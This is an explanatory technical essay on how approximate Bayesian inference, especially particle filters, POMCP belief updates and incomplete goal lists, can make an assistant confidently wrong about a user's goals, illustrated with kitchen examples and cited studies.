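# When approximate inference errors turn into confidently wrong beliefs about user goals

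## Inferring a person's goal, and what an overconfident belief is

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do or say. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. Psychologists study it as part of theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Engineers want machines to do it too, so that a robot can pass a person the object they are reaching for and an assistant can help a user with fewer instructions.

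A few actions usually fit many goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or dropped off a letter and rushed on to her next errand, or she may just be moving erratically. An observer can't tell which from her movement alone, so the best they can do is assign a probability to each explanation. An assistant that will act on those probabilities needs to get them right.

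### Bayes' rule for goals

The assistant starts with a prior, P(g), the probability of each goal g before it has seen anything. For each goal it also needs a likelihood, P(a | g), which is how probable the observed action a would be if the person had that goal. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The outcome is the goal posterior, the probabilities the assistant should hold after seeing the action:

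P(g | a) = P(g) P(a | g) / Σ_g′ P(g′) P(a | g′)

Suppose someone in a kitchen fills a kettle, and the assistant considers three goals.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of filling the kettle | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Coffee | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Soup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The products sum to 0.51, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. If the person actually wants coffee, an assistant forced to guess would wrongly guess tea. But it would not be confidently wrong, because it gives tea a probability of only 0.59. At that probability, it has good reason to ask or to wait for the next action.

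The likelihoods have to come from somewhere, and nobody has a table of how often soup-makers fill kettles. Inverse planning derives them from a planner, a program that finds a way to reach a given goal. The assistant asks, for each goal in turn, how well a plan for that goal would explain what the person did. Since people do not always take the best action, the planner's output needs some slack, and the commonest way to add it is the Boltzmann-rational model:

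P(a | s, g) = exp(−βQ_g(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(−βQ_g(s,a′))

Here s is the current situation, and Q_g(s,a) is the estimated cost of reaching goal g by a route that starts with action a. An action's probability falls exponentially as its estimated cost rises, at a rate set by β. When β = 0 the person acts at random, and when β is large the person almost always takes the action with the lowest estimated cost.

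The kettle numbers fit this model with β = 1 if the person has two options, filling the kettle or doing something else. For tea, the alternative costs 0.41 more than the kettle, which gives a likelihood of 0.6. For coffee the two cost the same, perhaps because there is a coffee machine on the counter. For soup a saucepan is cheaper by 0.85. Doubling β moves the posterior to 0.66, 0.28 and 0.06. The action has not changed, but an assistant that takes the person to be more careful reads more into it. (Some models infer β along with the goal instead of fixing it.)

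There is decent evidence that people reason roughly this way. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals and asked them to rate which goal it was heading for. While the dot's path was close to the shortest route to two of the goals, people rated those two similarly. Once the dot had rounded an obstacle and stepped towards one of them, people no longer doubted which goal it was heading for. Bayes' rule gives the same pattern, because an action that is equally likely under two goals doesn't change their relative probability.

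### Calibrated and overconfident beliefs

A posterior over a person's possible goals is calibrated if its probabilities match how often those goals turn out to be the true ones. Of the goals it gives a 90% probability, nine in ten should be the true goal. The posterior is overconfident if the goals it favours are true less often than its probabilities imply.

When the assistant's model of the person is correct, the exact posterior is calibrated. If people in 100 kitchens choose goals at the rates in the prior and act at the rates in the likelihoods, then on average 51 of them fill a kettle, of whom 30 want tea, 15 coffee and 6 soup. The exact posterior for tea is therefore 30/51, or about 0.59. If the assistant instead uses a shortcut that returns 0.97 for tea whenever someone fills a kettle, tea is still the right answer in only 30 of the 51 kitchens, so the shortcut adds 38 percentage points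 of confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

The general version of this is a standard result in statistics. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) states that if a quantity is drawn from the prior and the data from the likelihood, 95% intervals from the exact posterior contain the true value 95% of the time. Intervals from an approximate posterior have no such guarantee and can be too narrow. In one demonstration, the paper deliberately shrinks a bell-shaped posterior to a third of its proper width. Intervals labelled 95% would then contain the true value only about 49% of the time.

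Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. An assistant that ignored the kettle and kept reporting its prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated but useless; *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (2023) proves that the prior is always calibrated. Calibration also holds only on average over the prior, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to statistical practice, points out, so it can fail for any particular value of the unknown. If someone drinks only coffee, the assistant will still favour tea every time they fill the kettle, even though its beliefs are calibrated across the population.

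One confident mistake does not prove overconfidence, which has to be judged over many beliefs. A calibrated assistant is wrong about one in twenty of the beliefs it holds with 95% confidence. Over twenty independent beliefs held at that level, the chance of at least one error is 64%. Four or more errors would be evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated assistant would make that many in fewer than 2% of such sets.

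*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) argues that overconfidence is worse than underconfidence in science, because understating uncertainty can lead researchers to reject a true theory, while overstating it only delays the rejection of a false one. The argument applies partly to assistants. An assistant that is never sure of anything asks more questions and gives less help, but it is less likely to go ahead with the wrong drink.

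### Three causes of a confident mistake

Suppose the person in the kitchen now opens a tin marked "tea", and that people who want tea do this with probability 0.9, while people who want coffee or soup do it with probability 0.05. The posterior for tea rises to 0.96 and the posterior for coffee falls to 0.03, although the person still wants coffee.

This could be bad luck. One coffee drinker in twenty opens the tea tin, perhaps by mistake, and this could have been one of those mornings. In that case, nothing needs repair, because the assistant's model and arithmetic are right and its belief is calibrated. A calibrated posterior of 0.96 is wrong about one time in 27.

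The model could also be wrong, which is called model misspecification. For example, this person might keep ground coffee in an old tea tin. The likelihood under coffee should then have been 0.9, and the correct posterior about 0.66 for tea and 0.33 for coffee. The assistant will keep reporting 0.96 for tea even if its arithmetic is perfect.

Misspecification is a real risk because the Boltzmann-rational model describes people crudely. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which presents a system that infers goals from written descriptions, uses the model but acknowledges that it accounts only for non-systematic departures from the best action. People's departures are often systematic. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of someone who takes the longer route to work four days in a row; the model still predicts the shorter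 route on the fifth day. On recordings of people playing the cooking game Overcooked, they found that the model's predictions were no more accurate than random guessing. The goal was known in that test and the model only had to predict actions, but a model that cannot explain actions given the goal is poorly suited to inferring goals from actions.

People also act sensibly on mistaken ideas about the world. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) watched 12 people play a moon-landing game and found that they steered as though gravity were weaker than it was. In a separate simulation, a standard method assumed that the simulated user understood the environment and learned the wrong objective from the user's behaviour. Predictions can also be wrong because of how a model counts similar options. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) offered people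 one path to the left of an obstacle and three near-identical ones to the right. The Boltzmann-rational model, which treats each path as a separate option, predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest case from goal inference itself. An agent in a maze wants a blue gem, starts on a bad route, and doubles back for a key it needs. After it turned round, human observers shifted to the blue gem, but a Boltzmann-rational observer kept giving high probability to a yellow one, even though it applied Bayes' rule exactly to the action probabilities it had computed. Its model treats undoing a move as a fairly likely mistake, so the turn was only weak evidence against the yellow gem.

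The remaining cause is approximation error, the gap between the posterior the assistant computes and the exact posterior of the same model. An example is the shortcut that gave tea a probability of 0.97 based on the kettle alone. The error came from the computation, since the model was fine and the evidence was ordinary.

### Telling a bad model from a bad computation

Misspecification and approximation error look alike from outside because both produce a steady run of confident mistakes. They can be separated by comparing the assistant's belief with the result of exact inference on the same model, since any difference must come from the computation. If the assistant reports 0.97 after the kettle and the exact calculation gives 0.59, the approximation caused the error. If it reports 0.96 after the tin and the exact calculation also gives 0.96, more computation will not help. Either the model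 is wrong or that morning's evidence was misleading by chance, and only observing more mornings can show which.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, used this comparison on a game called Block Words, in which an observer guesses what word someone is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. They first fitted their model of the player using exact inference, so as not to mistake flaws in the sampling for flaws in the model, and tuned the sampling method afterwards. Side by side, the two differed early in a game. With only two hypotheses per run, the sampling method leaned towards words that completed the first few letters, while the exact posterior was much more uncertain. That is approximation error in the direction of overconfidence, in a real goal-inference task. The study scored both methods mainly on their resemblance to human guesses, though, and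 did not measure calibration. (The sampling method resembled people slightly more closely than exact inference did. People commit early too.)

Comparing an approximate method with an exact solution can also support using the approximation. Reddy and colleagues made this comparison in a small grid world for their method of learning what users believe about the environment, and the answers did not differ significantly.

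Exact inference is feasible only on small problems, where shortcuts are least likely to fail, so a shortcut that passes there may still fail on a larger problem. Simulation partly gets around this limit. *Bayesian Workflow* recommends it because with real data it can be impossible to tell a modelling problem from a computing problem. If the tester draws goals from the prior and actions from the model, the model is correct for that data. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) explains that exact posteriors must then average out to the prior. In the kitchen example, the posterior for tea is 0.59 in the 51% of cases where someone fills the kettle and 0.41 in the rest, which averages to the prior of 0.5. Replacing 0.59 with the shortcut's 0.97 raises the average to about 0.69, so the tester can detect the error without computing the exact posterior.

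### Why assistants approximate at all

With three drinks and one action, exact inference takes a line of arithmetic, but larger problems take much more work. In Block Words, nine to eleven blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words, depending on the round, and each word is a possible goal. Each goal needs its own planning, because the likelihood depends on how much effort it would take to reach that goal. If G is the number of goals, B the planning budget (the amount of search allowed at each step) and T the number of observed actions, the work grows as G × B × T. With 807 words, a budget of 100 and ten actions, interpreting the actions takes on the order of 800,000 search steps.

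Planning properly for every goal can be infeasible. In the 2020 experiments by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, one baseline tried to work out good actions for each goal in advance by repeatedly updating estimates for randomly sampled situations. On a computer-security task with 20 possible goals and around 10^30 possible states, it gave the true goal a typical probability of 0.05 after five hours of preparation, the same as a blind guess. This approximation error produced too little confidence, so shortcuts don't always err towards certainty.

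Hidden plans add a further burden. An observer sees actions and never the plan behind them, and one goal usually admits many plans. If the person's planning is itself partly random, the likelihood of a goal is a sum over every plan p that might have produced the behaviour:

P(a | g) = Σ_p P(p | g) P(a | p)

With four possible moves at each of twenty steps, there are about a trillion sequences to consider. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the exact posterior in their 2020 model intractable for this reason. The Block Words model avoided summing over sequences only because its simulated planner was deterministic, so each goal led to a single policy.

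Accepting an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty either. Kwisthout and van Rooij's *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* reviews proofs that this kind of Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general (roughly, no known method stays fast as problems grow) and that most forms of approximating it are equally hard. A few samples can be enough in favourable cases, such as when the unobserved details rarely change which explanation is most probable. The paper also distinguishes several meanings of "approximate". A method might guarantee an explanation almost as probable as the best one, but that explanation may be completely different, for instance that someone wants coffee when the best explanation is that they want tea.

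So assistants take shortcuts that leave out different parts of the calculation. A particle filter tracks a limited set of weighted guesses about the goal and updates the weights after each user action. A proposal supplies a few candidate goals when the full list is too long to check. A reduced planning budget cuts short the simulated search for a plan to reach each goal. Variational methods fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, and trained neural networks learn to output a distribution over goals directly. A language model can skip the explicit calculation and guess what the user wants from the user's words.

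## Particle filters that lose the true goal

Each weighted guess in a particle filter is called a particle, and it often holds a plan as well as a goal. The assistant's probability for tea is the total weight of the particles whose goal is tea. The same method works well for robots tracking their own position in a building. But a filter loses a goal much more easily than a position, because a goal usually stays the same while the person pursues it.

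### The algorithm in the kitchen

In the earlier kitchen example, the prior is 0.5 for tea, 0.3 for coffee and 0.2 for soup. A filter with ten particles begins by sampling ten goals from this prior. Suppose it draws five tea particles, three coffee and two soup, which matches the prior exactly and happens in about one run in twelve. All ten particles start with the same weight.

When the person fills the kettle, the filter multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of that action under the particle's goal:

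w_i (new) ∝ w_i (old) × P(a | g_i)

The multipliers are 0.6 for tea, 0.5 for coffee and 0.3 for soup. After the filter normalises the weights to sum to one, each tea particle has a weight of 0.118, each coffee particle 0.098 and each soup particle 0.059. Summing the weights by goal gives 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12, which is the exact posterior. A less lucky draw of seven tea particles, two coffee and one soup would have given tea a probability of 0.76.

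The last step is resampling. The filter draws ten new particles from the old ones, picking each with probability equal to its weight, and gives the new ones equal weights. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, explains that this repeatedly discards low-weight particles and replicates high-weight ones, which concentrates computation on plausible hypotheses. On average, resampling leaves each goal's share of the weight unchanged, so soup, with 12% of the weight, gets an average of 1.2 of the ten new particles. But particles come in whole numbers, and in 29% of runs soup gets none.

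Suppose the filter skips resampling after the kettle, and the person then opens the tea tin. The weights move to 0.96 for tea, 0.03 for coffee and 0.01 for soup, which again match exact inference. If the filter resamples now, all ten new particles are tea in 68% of runs, and in those runs the assistant's probability for tea rises from 0.96 to 1. The person then takes out a coffee grinder, which people who want coffee do with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.01. Exact inference now gives coffee a probability of 0.71. The filter with ten tea particles still gives tea a probability of 1, because the grinder shrinks all ten weights by the same factor and normalising restores them.

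To avoid needless losses, many filters resample only when the weights have become very unequal. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / Σ_i w_i²

It equals the number of particles N when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single particle has everything. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) describes it as the equivalent number of equally weighted particles. In the kitchen it is 9.5 after the kettle and 5.4 after the tin, when the five tea particles hold nearly all the weight. (It cannot register a goal that has no particle at all.)

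### Weight collapse, and how many particles would be enough

A filter that never resampled would have a different problem. Each particle's weight is multiplied by the probability it gives each observed action, so small differences compound. If one particle gives each action a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.4, the first has 99% of their combined weight after twenty actions. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) notes that with a standard way of proposing particles, the variance of the weights can only increase over time, until all but one particle have negligible weight. *A forward-only scheme for online learning of proposal distributions in particle filters* (2026) also states that without resampling, a few particles would end up with most of the weight and give a poor approximation.

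A particle filter should sometimes concentrate its weight on one goal. If the person wants tea, the exact posterior will also end up near 1 for tea. But the concentration can be misleading when each particle holds a plan as well as a goal. One tea particle may have the person fetching a mug first and another may start with milk, and each action favours some of these plans over others. Eventually one goal-and-plan pair has nearly all the weight, so its goal gets nearly all the probability, even though plans for other goals that the filter happened not to sample might have explained the actions equally well.

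How many particles would prevent this? Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, give a general answer. Importance sampling means drawing samples from one distribution, the proposal, and reweighting them to represent another, the target. A filter that never resamples does exactly this if it draws its particles from the prior and weights them towards the posterior. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the number of samples needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the proposal. For goals this is

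D = Σ_g P(g | a) log [ P(g | a) / P(g) ]

which measures how far the evidence has moved the belief. After the kettle D is only 0.03, and after the tin it is 0.53, so exp(D) is still below two. If the evidence settles on a goal that had prior probability p, D approaches log(1/p) and the requirement approaches 1/p. A goal with a prior of 1% therefore needs on the order of a hundred particles. With a fixed list of goals and no plans, the requirement stops growing there.

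When the samples include plans, the number needed keeps growing, because each new action rules out more of what the filter sampled. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, it grows exponentially with the number of observations. The proposal treats each yes-or-no outcome as a fair coin flip, while the target makes one outcome more likely than the other. If the more likely outcome has probability 0.9 under the target, their formula gives about 40 samples for ten observations, 1,600 for twenty and 100 million for fifty.

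Their result for normalised weights, the kind a particle filter uses, also describes what happens when there are too few samples. Suppose the sample is smaller than exp(D) by a factor of e^t, and consider the set of hypotheses that the evidence has made more probable by a factor of at most exp(D − t/2). With a chance of at least 1 − e^(−t/2), the estimate gives this set a probability of exactly 1. For a sample 400 times too small, that chance is about 95%. Yet the set's true probability can be close to zero, and will be whenever the log of the factor by which the evidence raises a hypothesis's probability varies little across plausible hypotheses. The theorem is about sampling in general and nobody derived it for goals, but it precisely describes how an estimate can give all the probability to hypotheses that almost certainly do not include the truth.

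Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, gives an intuitive reason why the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the distance between prior and posterior. N weighted particles are furthest from where they started when one of them has all the weight, and that distance is log N. If the evidence has moved the posterior further than log N from the prior, no weighting of those particles can represent it. His proof covers only unnormalised weights, though he expects the approach to extend to normalised ones.

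### Missing from the first draw

The true goal can also be missing from the initial particles. If a goal has prior probability q, the chance that none of n sampled particles holds it is (1 − q)^n. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, use the same expression to show that n must be large compared with 1/q, since otherwise the estimated probability is exactly zero in a fixed share of runs. With 50 particles and a goal whose prior is 1%, the chance of missing it is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Reducing that to 5% takes about 300 particles.

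A single rare goal does little damage to calibration because few people have it, but many rare goals together do a lot. If the filter samples fifty particles from a hundred equally likely goals, it misses the true goal in 60% of runs, whichever goal that is. Sampling fifty words uniformly from the 807 in the hardest round of Block Words would miss the true word 94% of the time.

If the set of sampled goals is fixed, weighting and resampling can't recover a missing goal, because they only rescale, copy or delete existing particles. The usual remedy is rejuvenation, which replaces particles with new guesses. Normalising also hides the problem, since the weights sum to one however badly every remaining goal explains the person's behaviour.

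More evidence then makes the filter more confident in a wrong goal. Suppose each action has a probability of 0.5 under the true goal, 0.4 under a similar goal and 0.2 under each of the other 98. After ten actions, the exact posterior gives the true goal 0.89 and the similar one 0.10. A filter with fifty particles, including one for the similar goal and none for the true one, gives the similar goal 0.95 because it can't assign any probability to the true goal.

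### Certainty from copying alone

Resampling can also make a filter certain when there is no evidence at all. Suppose N particles have equal weights, and the filter resamples them anyway. Define the diversity V as the chance that two particles, picked at random with replacement, hold different goals:

V = 1 − Σ_g p_g²

where p_g is the share of particles with goal g. Now pick two particles from the resampled set. With probability 1/N the two picks land on the same particle, so the goals match. Otherwise they are separate particles, each copied from an independently chosen member of the old set, so they differ with probability V. The expected diversity after one round is therefore (1 − 1/N)V, and after k rounds it is (1 − 1/N)^k V.

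| Particles | Diversity left after 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | almost none |
| 50 | 67% | 13% |
| 100 | 82% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 90% |

Once the diversity reaches zero, every particle holds the same goal, and the filter assigns that goal a probability of 1. Chance determines which goal remains. A goal's expected share does not change from round to round, so if five of ten particles start with tea, all ten end up with tea in half of all runs. Averaged over many runs, the probability of tea is still 0.5, which is correct. Someone who tested the filter by averaging its answers would therefore find nothing wrong, even though an assistant acts on a single run, where the probability is either 0 or 1.

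If the filter starts from the exact posterior after the kettle and resamples until one goal is left, it settles on each drink with that drink's posterior probability. The person wants each drink with the same probability, but independently of which one the filter settled on, so the filter is right with probability 0.59² + 0.29² + 0.12², or about 45%. Yet it assigns the drink it settled on a probability of 100%. Guessing tea every time would be right 59% of the time.

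Real filters usually do better than this calculation suggests, because it assumes multinomial resampling, which picks each new particle independently. Systematic and stratified schemes spread their picks evenly across the weights, so when the weights are equal they copy every particle once. A filter that resamples only after the ESS falls wouldn't resample equal weights at all.

Neither protection is complete when particles include plans, as in Sequential Inverse Plan Search (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020). For example, a filter might have five tea particles and five coffee particles, all with equal weight and each with its own plan. The person opens the left-hand cupboard. One tea plan and one coffee plan gave that action a probability of 0.9, and the other eight plans gave it 0.05. The action is not evidence for either drink, so tea still has half the weight. But the ESS has dropped from 10 to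 3, so a filter that resamples when the ESS is below 5 will resample. With multinomial resampling, only a quarter of runs keep five particles for each drink. In a third of runs, one drink gets at least seven of the ten particles, which raises the assistant's belief in that drink from 0.5 to at least 0.7 without any evidence. Systematic resampling would usually keep the split closer to even, but the error can still build up over many such actions.

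### Why a fixed goal is worse off than a moving state

A particle filter tracking a robot's position also loses diversity each time it deletes and copies particles. But it then moves every particle forward with some random noise, so ten copies of one position soon become ten slightly different positions. A fixed goal has no such movement, so its copies stay identical.

Every particle has a parent in the previous round, and tracing parents back leads to one of the particles from the first draw. Since goals never change, each particle has the same goal as that original ancestor, so the filter can't hold more goals than it has surviving ancestors. Brown, Johansen and colleagues (2020), in *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications*, note that the number of distinct ancestors falls rapidly as the filter runs for longer. This matters little for a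 robot that only estimates its current position, because the loss mostly affects estimates of earlier positions. It matters more for estimating a goal that the person chose at the outset, because that goal belongs to the early part of the history.

*Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (Koskela, Johansen and colleagues, 2019) describes a trade-off in how often to resample. Resampling less often preserves more ancestries but lets the weights become more unequal. Without any resampling, the variance of the estimates usually grows exponentially with the number of steps.

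The 2019 paper also tried to predict how fast ancestries merge. It set out to prove that the ancestries in a large particle filter follow the Kingman coalescent, population geneticists' standard model for the family tree of a sample of individuals. In this model, every pair of lineages merges at the same constant rate going back in time. Under multinomial resampling, the chance that two particles share a parent is on average Σ w_i², which is 1/ESS. With equal weights this is 1/N, as in the diversity calculation. In the cupboard example, where the ESS was 3, any two new particles have about a one-in-three chance of being copies of the same old one.

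The number of resampling rounds back to a common ancestor grows in proportion to the number of particles, N. With equal weights, the average under the Kingman model is about 2N rounds for a large sample of particles, so a filter with 100 particles would take around 200 rounds to reduce its ancestry to one particle. Most everyday tasks are shorter than that, which suggests that drift alone is mainly a danger for filters with few particles or a low ESS at each resampling.

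The proof wrongly assumed that, given how many offspring each parent has, offspring are assigned to parents at random. Several later papers, including one by Brown and colleagues, contain the same error. Sylvain Rubenthaler showed with a counterexample that the assumption fails when particles inherit their advantage. Koskela, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) repaired the result in *Genealogical processes of non-neutral population models under rapid mutation* by adding a condition. Roughly, particles must change fast enough that whatever helped a lineage at one merger no longer matters by the next.

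A fixed goal generally breaks that condition. If the evidence keeps favouring tea, a tea particle passes its advantage on to every descendant. The corrected theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a filter that is steadily learning about a fixed goal, though it does cover the case where all weights are equal, because the added condition then holds automatically. Ancestries probably merge faster when the goal is fixed, since the favoured goal's lineages take over. Some of that is proper learning and some is accidental loss, and the two can't be told apart from the ancestries. The 2026 paper also qualifies the advice to use stratified or systematic resampling, because multinomial resampling can produce fewer mergers than either in some edge cases.

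### Particle deprivation in POMCP

An assistant often has to act, for example by fetching a mug, asking a question or waiting, while it is still working out the user's goal. Planners treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Silver and Veness's *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* introduced POMCP, a widely used method for such problems. POMCP simulates many possible futures in a search tree and stores its belief as a set of unweighted particles. It scales to very large problems, including a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states.

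To update the belief, the algorithm picks a particle at random, simulates the action the agent took, and checks the simulated observation against the real one. It keeps the new state as a particle if they match and discards it otherwise, repeating this until it has K particles. For an assistant, the observation would be what the user does. A particle in which the user wants coffee survives only if the simulated user happens to do what the real user did.

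POMCP draws each surviving particle independently, with a probability proportional to its old share multiplied by the likelihood of the observation. This is equivalent to weighting followed by multinomial resampling, so POMCP in effect resamples after every observation, however uninformative, and the drift described above occurs at every step. Silver and Veness acknowledge that running the process for many steps can cause particle deprivation, where the belief runs short of distinct particles. They counter it by adding new particles, for instance by adding noise to existing ones. Noise makes sense for a position, but it is less clear what a slightly perturbed version of "wants tea" would be.

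The full algorithm saves computation by reusing the simulations from its tree search as the next belief, which makes particle shortages more likely. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (Galesloot, Simão and colleagues, 2023) explains that the number of particles then depends on how often the search happened to pass through the actual sequence of events. Suppose the assistant runs 1,000 simulations, and 200 of them use waiting, the action it finally takes. Its belief is the exact posterior after the tea tin, which gives tea a probability of 0.96. The person then takes out the grinder. Only about seven of the 200 simulations will match that, and the next belief has to start from those seven. The set of particles is smallest just after a surprising action, when the assistant most needs to reconsider.

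In the extreme case, no simulation matches the observation and the filter is left empty. Galesloot and colleagues studied this problem in teams of agents, where each extra agent multiplies the number of possible observations and so makes a match less likely. When the filter was empty, their planner chose random actions because it had no belief to plan from. They replaced the matching step with a separate weighted filter, and one version of the planner then earned higher returns on all three test problems, which were tasks such as fighting fires and collecting rocks. Another version gained on some and did the same or worse on one. The study measured reward and did not report how often a belief was confidently wrong. A filter full of copies of the wrong goal is harder to notice than an empty one because it still runs normally.

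How the planner replenishes its particles also matters. *POMP++* (Giuliari, Castellini and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot that searches an unfamiliar home for an object. The standard method refilled the belief mostly with locations already in it, so newly discovered places got too little probability and the robot tended not to look there. *POMP++* instead adds particles spread evenly over the new locations. An assistant that replenished its particles from the surviving goals would likewise add particles without adding any new goals.

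### A particle filter built for goals

In *Goal Inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2025), an observer uses a particle filter to try to work out where a moving agent is going. The agent's intent has three parts: the centre of the target area, its radius and the time by which the agent means to arrive. The observer assumes that, apart from small disturbances, the agent heads towards the centre at a speed proportional to the remaining distance and fast enough to arrive on time.

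A Rao-Blackwellized particle filter samples some of the unknowns and computes the rest with a formula. Here each particle is a guess about the intent. Given that guess, a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking with Gaussian noise, predicts the agent's position. The particle's weight is then multiplied by the probability of the observed position under that prediction. The filter needs fewer particles because it doesn't have to sample positions too. This design also makes the fixed-goal problem easy to see, because each particle keeps the same intent for as long as it exists.

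The filter resamples when the effective sample size (ESS) falls below a threshold, N₀. It keeps the N₀ particles with the highest weights and copies them in proportion to those weights, rounding down. Rounding down leaves fewer than N₀ places unfilled, and the filter fills them with new particles at random positions. A lost goal can therefore return, but only if a new particle lands near it. Ordinary resampling is correct on average, but this method's average is not the exact posterior, because the filter always deletes the particles outside the top N₀ and gives the new particles the same weight as the copies without testing them against earlier observations.

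Wang and colleagues also warn against using the heaviest particle as the estimate. If three particles in different places have nearly equal weights, the heaviest is wrong about two times in three. They therefore replace each particle with a bell-shaped distribution and add the distributions together. The "complete" estimator uses all the particles, and the "reduced" one uses only the N heaviest, where N is the ESS.

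They tested the filter in 100 simulated trials with 1,200 particles. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

| Measure | Reduced estimator | Complete estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Time to infer the intent | 3.28 s ± 2.28 | 3.28 s ± 2.28 |
| Final error in position | 0.225 m ± 0.295 | 0.231 m ± 0.295 |
| Final error in radius | 0.264 m ± 0.636 | 0.274 m ± 0.626 |
| Final error in arrival time | 0.729 s ± 0.699 | 0.732 s ± 0.697 |

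The filter usually found the target well before the agent was halfway there. The reduced estimator had slightly smaller errors, but the differences were tiny compared with the spread between trials. According to the table, dropping the light particles did not harm the final estimate in these tests.

The paper's main theorem gives lower bounds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true intent and each estimate, which the paper treats as a measure of information leakage. A lower bound means that the estimate is at least that far from the truth, so it does not limit how wrong the estimate can be. The theorem also bounds the gap between the two estimators, so that one can stand in for the other, but both can be overconfident even when they agree closely.

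The experiment could have measured overconfidence, because the simulated agent's movement matched the filter's assumptions, which removes most of the risk of a wrong model. But it reports errors only in metres and seconds, does not measure how often the true target fell inside the filter's 90% probability region, and used only one number of particles. Its criterion for having inferred the intent is also loose. The inference time is recorded when the divergence falls below 50 and stays bounded. For an estimate concentrated on a single point, a divergence of 50 corresponds to a position error of ten of the estimate's own standard deviations, so a filter could meet the criterion while assigning almost all its probability to the wrong place.

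## Goals the assistant never considers

A particle filter can delete the true goal partway through a task. The true goal can also be missing from the start, because the designer left it off the list or because the procedure that proposes candidates never generated it. Bayes' rule then divides all the probability among the remaining goals.

### Leaving coffee off the list

After the kettle, the products of prior and likelihood were 0.30 for tea, 0.15 for coffee and 0.06 for soup. Without coffee on its list, the assistant divides by 0.36 instead of 0.51, and tea rises from 0.59 to 0.83. The person has done nothing new. In general, if the exact posterior gives the missing goals a total probability of m, leaving them out multiplies the probability of every listed goal by

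1 / (1 − m)

Here m is 0.29 and the factor is 1.42. If m were 0.02, the omission would hardly matter. But m changes, and it grows fastest when the person is pursuing an omitted goal.

Suppose the person, who wants coffee, now takes out the grinder, which as before has a probability of 0.9 under coffee and 0.01 under each of the other goals. Exact inference raises coffee to 0.97 and cuts tea to 0.02. The assistant without coffee on its list stays at 0.83 for tea, because the grinder is equally unlikely under tea and soup. Next the person takes down a mug, which people do with probability 0.5 for either hot drink and 0.1 for soup. Because the mug is equally likely under tea and coffee, the exact probability of tea remains 0.02. But the assistant compares tea only with soup, so it raises tea to 0.96 and becomes more confident in the wrong goal.

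Failing to consider coffee is an approximation error if the assistant's model of the person includes coffee but the assistant skipped it to save time, and misspecification if the designer never put coffee in the model. A designer may not notice the missing goal by reading the list of goals. *Fault Trees*, a study of how people judge diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, found that people were quite insensitive to what the diagrams left out.

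Biologists have met the same problem when comparing evolutionary trees. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, reduce it to a fair coin and two equally wrong hypotheses, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6, so the tosses contain no information in favour of either. The odds in favour of the second hypothesis are 1.5 raised to the power of heads minus tails, so twelve more heads than tails gives it a probability above 99%, however many tosses it took. One hypothesis or the other gets a probability above 99% in about 73% of datasets after 1,000 tosses, and in about 99% after a million.

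An assistant rarely sees 1,000 actions, but the probabilities that two goals give an action are often further apart than 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose a person chooses between two options twenty times, and their true goal, which isn't on the assistant's list, makes both options equally likely. The list has two goals, one that gives the first option a 20% chance each time and one that gives it an 80% chance. In about half of all cases, the assistant will end up more than 99% sure of one of these goals, and chance will determine which one.

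Yang and Zhu also tested two hypotheses where one was less wrong than the other, putting the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. The better one eventually dominates, but after 1,000 tosses the worse one still has more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of datasets. Yang and Zhu conclude that the method may become overconfident before it becomes reliable. This happens only when the hypotheses err in opposite directions. If both err in the same direction, as with 0.4 and 0.42, the less wrong one dominates.

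*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar behaviour in published work in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model received nearly all the probability even though other measures of fit showed no large differences between the models.

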